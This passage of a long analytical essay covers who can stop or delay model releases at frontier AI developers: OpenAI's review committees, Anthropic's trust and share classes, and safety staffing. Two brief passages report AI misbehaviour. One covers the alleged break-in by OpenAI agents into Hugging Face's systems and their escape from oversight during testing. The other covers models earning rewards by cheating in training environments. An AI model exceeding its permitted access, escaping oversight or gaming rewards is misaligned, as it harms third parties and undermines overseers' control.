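A company may have controls even if its framework doesn't name who can stop a release. Google and Meta are large listed companies with established management structures, and their executives may conduct a strict review that the frameworks don't mention. But employees who wanted to stop a launch could cite little in the published text to support them.

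### Who the reviewers are

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could therefore replace the chair or wait for members' terms to run out. OpenAI also pays the members and, in its framework, asks them to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

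Reviewers at other companies are very senior and often have other duties. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, succeeding another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) lists the company's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a co-founder, Shane Legg, as head of the AGI Safety Council.

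Seniority would have solved many of the problems that ethics staff described to Ali and colleagues. Product managers who could ignore a fairness team with no budget cannot easily ignore a founder. Naming an officer also fits the evidence from American employers, where diversity measures worked best when somebody was responsible for the result. But a chief science officer helps to build the models he must judge, and a founder's wealth depends on the company's value. Such a person may refuse a reckless launch because he has so much to lose from a disaster, but he is less well placed to notice that his own researchers have been too optimistic about a test.

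OpenAI's board committee is further from the products, because its members are directors and none manages a product team. They sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. The separation is incomplete because the Foundation also holds a large equity stake in the company, so it benefits financially when the company does well.

None of these bodies routinely publishes its individual decisions. Anthropic's risk reports give the company's reasons for going ahead, so outsiders can dispute them, as METR did over the survey of 16 employees. OpenAI also publishes reasons. Both companies write these explanations after their internal discussions have ended, and readers cannot tell whether a reviewer wanted a different result.

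### Reviews that companies skipped or hurried

The earliest well-documented failure involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that was supposed to check new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but the company later confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board approved them later.

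OpenAI's directors were slow to hear about the missing approval. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, executives did not bring it up at a long board meeting, and an employee told one of the independent directors about it in a hallway afterwards.

Microsoft's admission makes the Indian test unusually good evidence of a gap between policy and practice. The test was small and took place before either company had a safety framework, so it does not show how OpenAI's current review bodies perform. It does show that reviewers can refuse only what somebody brings to them, a weakness that a better charter would not fix by itself. The people who knew about the test were the ones who wanted to run it.

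OpenAI held the review for GPT-4o in a hurry. It released the model in May 2024, five months after publishing the first version of its framework. In July the Washington Post reported that leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a party before safety testing began, and that testers had about a week to do their work. One employee told the newspaper that the company had basically failed at the process. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said the tests had been completed, but acknowledged that the schedule was tight and that the company was rethinking its approach.

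Both sides agree that time was short but disagree about whether it mattered. It may not have mattered, because GPT-4o was well below the level at which the framework would have required OpenAI to withhold it. But once leaders had announced a date internally, the testers could affect the launch only by finding something bad enough to cancel it. A result that called for two more weeks of work would have been much harder to raise. The scientist who told Ahlawat and colleagues about getting three months before a launch, whatever the team found, was in the same position.

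Anthropic's known lapses are smaller, and the company disclosed them itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. The company judged that the risk was minimal and that the extra days had produced better tests. It then extended the interval between tests to six months.

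Anthropic missed the deadline by three days, which is trivial, and a company trying to hide its failings would probably not have published this list. But Anthropic alone judged whether the lapses mattered, and it responded to the missed deadline by loosening the rule to allow more time between checks. The longer interval may well have been sensible, since rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, but it also let the company go longer without checking a model.

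### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its board committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after launching GPT-4o. The committee was led by the chair, Bret Taylor, and fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). They had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board on the safety of the company's projects.

OpenAI formed the committee in the same month that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran the team working on long-term risks, left and the company dissolved their team. According to a Bloomberg report in The Irish Times, the new committee had three outside directors and six employees, including Altman, the chief executive, so most members were examining their own employer's safeguards. That made sense for a quick internal review, because outside directors could not have inspected the technology without help, but it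 left the committee poorly placed to overrule Altman.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June. Altman left in September, at the end of the committee's review (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Peters reported in The Verge that the committee would now have authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, and that company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

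At least on paper, a committee that did not include the chief executive could now hold back a product he wanted to sell. The committee still depended on his managers for briefings, though it could demand more information. OpenAI (2025) told the Paris AI summit that the committee's role was to oversee major releases, and the framework the company published two months later left the day-to-day decision with the chief executive.

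In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing the change. In an agreement with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he would have the right to attend all the company board's meetings and to see the information it received about AI safety decisions.

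Kolter thought the agreement largely confirmed powers that the committee already had. The agreement's main effect on the committee was to keep its chair off the board responsible for the business, though the other three members sat on that board. The company would also find it harder to drop a promise to a state attorney general than one made only in a blog post.

It is much harder to establish whether the committee has used its powers. Kolter told AP, in an interview that Fortune republished, that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain protections were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has since withheld models, but this does not show that the committee intervened, because the chief executive can withhold a model too.

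Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He helped develop the now standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and had since worked on testing advanced models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation's more precise announcement, he is a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

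Christiano can understand a technical report without relying on managers to interpret it, and the Foundation described him as willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. This could matter more than a new formal power, since directors who cannot judge the evidence will tend to accept the company's reading of it. But he joins an existing committee and cannot stop a release alone. The appointment also limits what he can do for the government, where he remains a senior technical adviser but must now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

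### Risks that arise before a release

During an internal test two months before Christiano's appointment, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A power to delay releases was of little use because OpenAI was not releasing anything. The 2025 framework covered some agents used only internally and allowed reviews during development if the company's forecasts justified them, but it did not require the advisory group to clear each test or training run.

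On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI and the Foundation. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", knowing the models were dangerous. It also alleges that the company missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

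No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the committee's independence from the chief executive made little difference that summer, because no one stopped the tests in time despite the warning signs. The suit also puts pressure on the Foundation's directors, who must now answer in court for what happens in the company's laboratories as well as for what it sells.

OpenAI has begun to move its reviews to an earlier stage. In August, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted that much of the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI was already rewriting dated from 2023. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded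 for success. Such a rule would allow somebody to refuse permission long before there was a sales date. OpenAI was still working on the framework for putting it into practice.

Under the process OpenAI described in November, decisions from the safety review at each stage may go to the Safety Advisory Group, with the board committee overseeing them. The word "may" leaves open who chooses which decisions go to the group. If the managers responsible for a model choose which of its problems the group sees, the group has the same weakness as the Deployment Safety Board had in 2022.

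In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. These outside assessors can give the board evidence that did not come through management, if they are allowed to report to it directly, but they have no vote on whether a run continues.

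### The comparison with Meta's Oversight Board

When OpenAI made its committee independent in 2024, Peters compared the committee with the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's committee was made up entirely of OpenAI directors, whereas the Oversight Board has no Meta directors. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, and Meta must comply.

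*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026), written by two of the board's members, argues that overseers need the power to make some binding decisions, and funding that the company cannot take back when it dislikes the result. The paper says members should serve fixed, staggered terms, lose their seats only for cause, and come from many parts of the world. They should judge the company by standards it cannot change for convenience. The body should publish reasoned decisions and separate orders from advice, and the company should reply publicly to both.

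OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal committee of managers and fails nearly all of these conditions. The board committee comes closer because it has some binding power, but it does not publish reasoned decisions. Yoshino and Lemos call Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" and note that directors it appointed now form a majority of the board. They object that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override the trust.

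As evidence for their model, they cite more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, about 75% of which Meta has adopted in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. That count gives partial adoption the same weight as full adoption, and a small change to a help page the same weight as a major change of policy. They also have an obvious interest in the Board's reputation, though they admit that it remains a work in progress.

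More importantly, restoring a single post costs Meta almost nothing, and on broader policy, where compliance could be expensive, the Board only makes recommendations. Its record therefore shows that a company will accept binding outside decisions when each one costs little, but it is little evidence of whether a company would let outsiders postpone a product that brings in much of its revenue. Meta's own framework leaves the release of its AI models to its leadership team.

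There are practical obstacles too. The Oversight Board mostly considers posts that Meta has already dealt with, and it can take weeks to decide a case. Reviewers of a model like Heron would need access to secret technical details and would have to finish before the launch. Publishing their full decision might also reveal to criminals which safeguards were weak.

A company could meet some of the conditions without these problems. It could give reviewers longer terms, stop the chief executive from choosing them, and let them publish a short statement whenever leadership overruled their advice. It could also report each year how many models its review body examined, how many it asked to delay, and how many of those requests were refused. Kolter's committee could release those figures without revealing anything about a particular model, and outsiders would then have a way to tell whether a body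 that never refuses a release has had no reason to or isn't allowed to.

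## Who controls the company

At most companies, shareholders elect the directors, directors appoint the chief executive, and executives choose who sits on internal review bodies. If a safety officer refuses to approve a launch, an executive may be able to replace the officer. The directors can dismiss the executive, and whoever elects the directors can replace them. A review body can therefore resist commercial pressure only as long as the people at the top of this chain want it to.

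AI developers differ in who controls them. A charity appoints OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board, while seven founders control the majority of votes on most other questions. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI belong to larger companies and answer to their management.

### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explained, had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design this structure to protect the development of powerful AI from market incentives. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the board.

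On paper, then, nobody could overrule the directors. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff forced them to reverse the decision within five days.

Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use its models. It offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them held equity, and investors had been preparing to buy some of it at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. That sale was unlikely to go ahead if Altman and most of the staff left.

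The directors could have kept their seats, but the company would have had hardly any staff left. They agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four who had voted to dismiss him (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

Money was probably not the staff's only reason. Many of them admired Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision to them. Because the same people had financial and other motives, it is hard to tell how much equity affected the outcome.

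It is also unclear how much the dispute concerned safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to review Altman's dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that it followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from worries about product safety or the pace of development. But Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that investors will overturn a decision to hold back a dangerous model, though it is much better evidence that directors need the support of staff and suppliers to use their legal powers. Directors might win that support more easily for a three-month delay justified by test results than for the sudden dismissal of a popular chief executive.

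### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would have given up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both attorneys general have legal authority over charities, so they could have gone to court to stop the change.

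OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit into the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

A shareholder with 26% of the votes cannot normally choose a board, so the Foundation also received a special right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made this right a condition of not objecting to the deal. She also required the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This requirement is stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation.

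Another condition kept the Safety and Security Committee within the Foundation. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it, so executives cannot remove that power by relaxing the *Preparedness Framework*.

The arrangement depends on the Foundation's directors being willing to act against the company's management. When it began, seven of the eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board; only Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, did not. To replace the company's board, most of the Foundation's directors would have had to remove themselves from it. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 did not end the overlap.

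The attorneys general can still enforce the conditions, and California's has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. No investor or employee could have made the company keep its charity in control in 2025, so the conditions are one of the clearer cases of outside pressure changing who has authority at an AI developer. But under the conditions, staff can resign and suppliers can press their own interests as freely as they could in 2023.

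OpenAI may also gain public shareholders. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reported that Altman had signalled he would not go ahead amid growing safety risks.

### Anthropic's trust

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. Anthropic had an ordinary board with duties to shareholders, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust that would gradually gain the right to choose most of the directors. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the company wanted stability, but that she could imagine a similar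 crisis there.

Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes a special class of stock, Class T, that lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The number of directors they elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. When Anthropic created the trust, it also gave later investors a board seat of their own.

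In December 2023 the trust chose one of five directors. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion of the trust's influence that it gained a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the trust had chosen, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation, found his seat still empty in October. At that point the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

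The trust went five months without a working majority while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and its chief executive held the casting vote. Finding a suitable director can reasonably take that long, particularly before a listing.

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive or tell him what to do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They work through the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This makes a sudden intervention less likely than it was at OpenAI, but it also makes the trust slow to act.

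### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It has five classes of shares, and the public can buy one of them. The table draws on summaries of the prospectus in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and the newsletter thezvi.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
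| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company called Founder LLC, which has the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of the other three directors | No |
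| E | Employees other than the founders | A limited set of matters | No |

If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, the Class F share still has 50.1% of the vote. The founders need the special share because their ordinary holdings are modest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2% of the company, according to a person who spoke to The Information. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* called this one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. Going by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding at the listing.

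Amodei and the other six founders jointly control the Class F share through Founder LLC. Each has one vote, so any four can usually decide how to vote the share, though some decisions need a larger majority. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders if the founders cannot reach a majority. Public investors could then decide the result.

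The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three of them remain eligible for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers, according to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?* in The Standard. Staggered terms would stop an investor who bought most of the Class A shares from replacing all the shareholder-elected directors at once.

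#### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic created the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Outsiders have struggled to establish how this would work. The certificate in force before the listing required the trust's consent to convert its Class T stock, and loops found no provision in it for shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That provision was therefore probably in the unpublished trust agreement.

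thezvi concluded from a close reading of the new prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. This is where the Class E shares matter. They carry votes on special questions, almost entirely in proportion to the number of shares each employee has pledged to charity, and expire when the Class F share does.

An employee who has promised most of her shares to charity has less to gain personally from a rushed launch than a colleague who has kept his. This may make Class E holders more independent than OpenAI's staff were in 2023. But they still work for the founders, who influence their careers, and the value of their gifts depends on the share price. The arrangement gives employees a formal vote in disputes like the one OpenAI's employees settled by threatening to leave, and they can still make that threat.

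### A disputed launch

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary coding model, has the same structure as Anthropic, and Heron has crossed a capability threshold. The chief executive and four other founders want to launch it next week with the existing safeguards, but the safety officer wants another three months of work.

Under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the officer decide together, so Heron does not launch while the officer objects. The chief executive asks the board to replace the officer. The four directors chosen by the trust vote to keep the officer and the other three side with the chief executive, so the delay stands. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to force the launch, because shareholders do not vote on product launches.

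However, the vote would go the other way if just one of the trust's directors decided that three months was too long. The trust could remove that director and elect another, but it cannot order a delay itself, and customers might have been using Heron for weeks before the new director arrived. An empty seat would also change the result, because the directors would be split three to three and the tie-breaking rule that loops described would give the decision to the chief executive.

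If the trust's directors keep supporting the delay, the founders who want to launch can try to overrule the trust. Five of the seven founders agree, which is enough to decide how the Class F share votes on most matters. On thezvi's reading, they also need the employees' support. If the employees join them, they can overrule the trust and clear the way for directors who favour the launch. If the employees side with the officer, the trust keeps its powers and the delay continues. Organising such a vote could easily take longer than the delay, so the founders would be more likely to attempt it over a lasting disagreement than over one model.

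If the founders and the trust both want to delay a launch, investors have almost no way to force it. They cannot outvote the Class F share or remove the trust's directors, and two of the largest investors, Google and Amazon, hold shares that normally do not vote.

The same dispute would go differently at OpenAI. The chief executive could approve the launch over the objections of the internal advisory group, and the Safety and Security Committee could then halt it. Because he would have no shares to outvote the committee with, he would have to persuade his fellow directors at the Foundation, or rely on staff and investors to pressure them, as they did in 2023.

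### Developers inside larger companies

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, then spent years trying to regain some independence because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks about DeepMind's independence. DeepMind's leaders had considered legal structures like those nonprofits use, and in 2017 they had told staff that they planned to separate from Google. According to the Journal, a review board made up mostly of senior Google executives was to oversee DeepMind's work.

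DeepMind had little to bargain with. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and gave the combined group the job of building its leading commercial models. Google DeepMind's safety councils may have considerable influence, but only with the permission of a parent company that has already refused to make the laboratory independent. DeepMind's founders tried to change the terms after selling the company, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders wrote their unusual rules before they needed tens of billions of dollars, and new investors had to accept them.

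Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes and let him elect every director. The AI group is a division of the company, so he can make the final decision in a dispute between its safety reviewers and its product managers, and no outside shareholder can appeal against it.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it publicly. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Reuters noted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, published in The Straits Times, that the listing concentrated power with Musk. xAI's change of status shows that a public purpose offers little protection if the person who controls the company can drop it without anyone else's agreement.

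### Protection from investors or power for founders

Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warned that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public purpose, even if shareholders lost money. By this reasoning, the special shares let the founders make safety decisions that investors would otherwise punish.

Several facts support that reading. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. They could have designed the Class F share to elect the whole board, as Zuckerberg's shares can at Meta, but they let an independent trust choose four of the seven directors. People who wanted only to keep power would have had little reason to do that. Because seven people share the founders' vote, Anthropic is also less exposed than Meta or SpaceX to one person's bad judgement.

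The founders keep the Class F share however they use it, as long as enough of them remain eligible. They would not lose it for weakening the company's safety policy or ignoring its safety officer. They can use it to defeat a shareholder proposal for slower releases as easily as one for faster releases. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

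Investors sometimes want a company to be more cautious. At Meta, activist shareholders raised concerns about children's safety for years, but the company resisted them, and Zuckerberg's votes protected him from their pressure. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the issue. Westphal and Zajac's study of share buybacks also does not support the idea that executives whose positions are secure are better at keeping their commitments.

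The trust is the main check on the founders, and it needs technical expertise as well as independence. thezvi called it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. At the time of the filing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They have run large organisations and may be hard to intimidate, but they will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain a disputed test. Christiano, who could judge such a test himself, was an early member of the trust and now sits on OpenAI's committee.

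Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder and Dario's sister, sits on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust, which is meant to limit the founders, controls most of the board.

Few outsiders could enforce Anthropic's public purpose in court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and purpose. At a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A customer or member of the public who thought a model was dangerous could not bring such a suit. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general have a continuing role because of the charity's position.

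Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares at a discount because of the company's public purpose. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above its planned range, and they opened at $111.50. Buyers may believe that safety will be good for the business in the long run, or they may doubt that the founders will give up much revenue for it, and we can't tell which from the price.

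Both readings of the structure are partly right, because the same shares serve both purposes. The voting rules are strong evidence that the shares protect the founders from investors. Whether that protection makes the models safer depends on what the founders and employees want, and on whether the trust would oppose them if they wanted something unsafe.

Shares protect the founders only from pressure that comes through votes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release, and not to bend to business or political pressure. By then Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but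 has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of that falls due within a year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it could afford to delay a model for several months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon, which have no ordinary vote, more than $220 billion for cloud computing whether or not it uses the capacity.

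## Safety staff and safety teams

Directors and safety officers depend on the staff who test a model and build its safeguards, but AI developers publish very little about how many they employ. In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked four developers for figures, and they declined. The columnist then turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up about 3.4% of the total.

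### How Glass.ai made its estimate

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined that work broadly, including aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing chatbots from worsening users' mental health. It also counted generously, including people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

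These choices could make the estimate too high, but the method also misses people, such as testers who have no public profile or whose profile mentions only "research". Security engineers may be especially hard to find, since advertising their jobs can attract attackers. Nobody outside the companies can tell which error is larger, so 3.4% is only a rough guide.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that Glass.ai's estimate was too low, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. None of the companies gave its own figure.

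Anthropic's objection has some merit. Its published safety plan, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and Anthropic expects many of the goals to need people from many departments. Some individuals are also hard to classify as either safety or product staff. Ben Mann, one of the founders, was the company's lead product engineer and also concentrated on alignment and reducing harm, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026).

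A company that believes an outside estimate of its safety staff is wrong can publish a better one and explain whom it includes. It could count people who work mostly on safety separately from those who do some safety work. Without such figures, outsiders cannot check the claim that safety is everyone's job.

The word "safety" also covers more than the severe risks in the frameworks. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, describes Anthropic hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July. Their specialties ranged from nuclear weapons and explosives to cybercrime and financial fraud. A fraud specialist may have no part in deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

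A small team can be effective. One person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that Anthropic uses to guide its model Claude's behaviour, and about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize. The columnist uses these examples to show how few people do the work behind the companies' grand claims, but the examples also show that headcount is a poor measure of research. It is a better measure of work that has to be repeated for every model, such as testing safeguards or investigating alerts.

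### Growth, shares and labels

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary coding model, has 1,000 employees, of whom 60 work on safety. Two years later it has 4,000 employees and 120 safety staff. The company can truthfully say it has doubled its safety staff, though a critic could point out that they have fallen from 6% to 3% of the workforce.

The company then moves 80 engineers who already block spam and protect customer accounts into a new department called Safety and Trust. The company's safety staff now number 200, or 5% of its employees, although the engineers' jobs have not changed. A year later, it moves 50 of its original safety researchers into product teams and drops "safety" from their titles. An outside count of safety staff falls to 150, even if those researchers do the same work as before.

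The number of safety staff is the better measure of how much attention each model can get. If Heron's developer still releases two models a year, twice as many safety staff are now available for each, and their share of the workforce may have fallen only because the company hired a large sales force. The share is more informative about their influence inside the company, because 120 people among 4,000 are easier to outvote or overlook than 60 among 1,000.

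Anthropic has grown even faster. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its stock-market filing, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) summarises. Observer put the total at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, so the 119 people Glass.ai found would have been about 5% of the company. The share in March was probably slightly lower, because Anthropic was hiring quickly. To keep the same share in September, it would have needed about 275 such people.

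Much of that growth was in commercial jobs. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce over a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to a company study described in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Safety researchers could therefore become a smaller share of the workforce while their number relative to the people building models stays the same.

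Headcounts also leave out the work that AI agents do. In the same study, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees by August 2026, and 19 times as many in its research groups. Agents can help with safety tests, but they also produce far more code and experiments to check, so a safety team could fall behind even if it kept its share of the workforce.

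Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in the spring of 2026 its staff were creating reinforcement learning environments faster than the company could vet them. An automated system flagged environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, but a person then had to judge each one, and problems arose faster than the available staff could fix them. In some cases reviewers mistook a real warning for a false alarm, so the flawed environment stayed in training too long.

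Anthropic stopped changes to these environments for about a month while its staff rebuilt the system, and during that month it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. The company's backlog is much better evidence of a shortage of safety capacity than the percentage of its workforce that works on safety. Hiring is only one remedy for such a shortage. Anthropic slowed the incoming work and asked the people who had built the environments to repair them.

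### Teams that companies dissolved

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had lost priority to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

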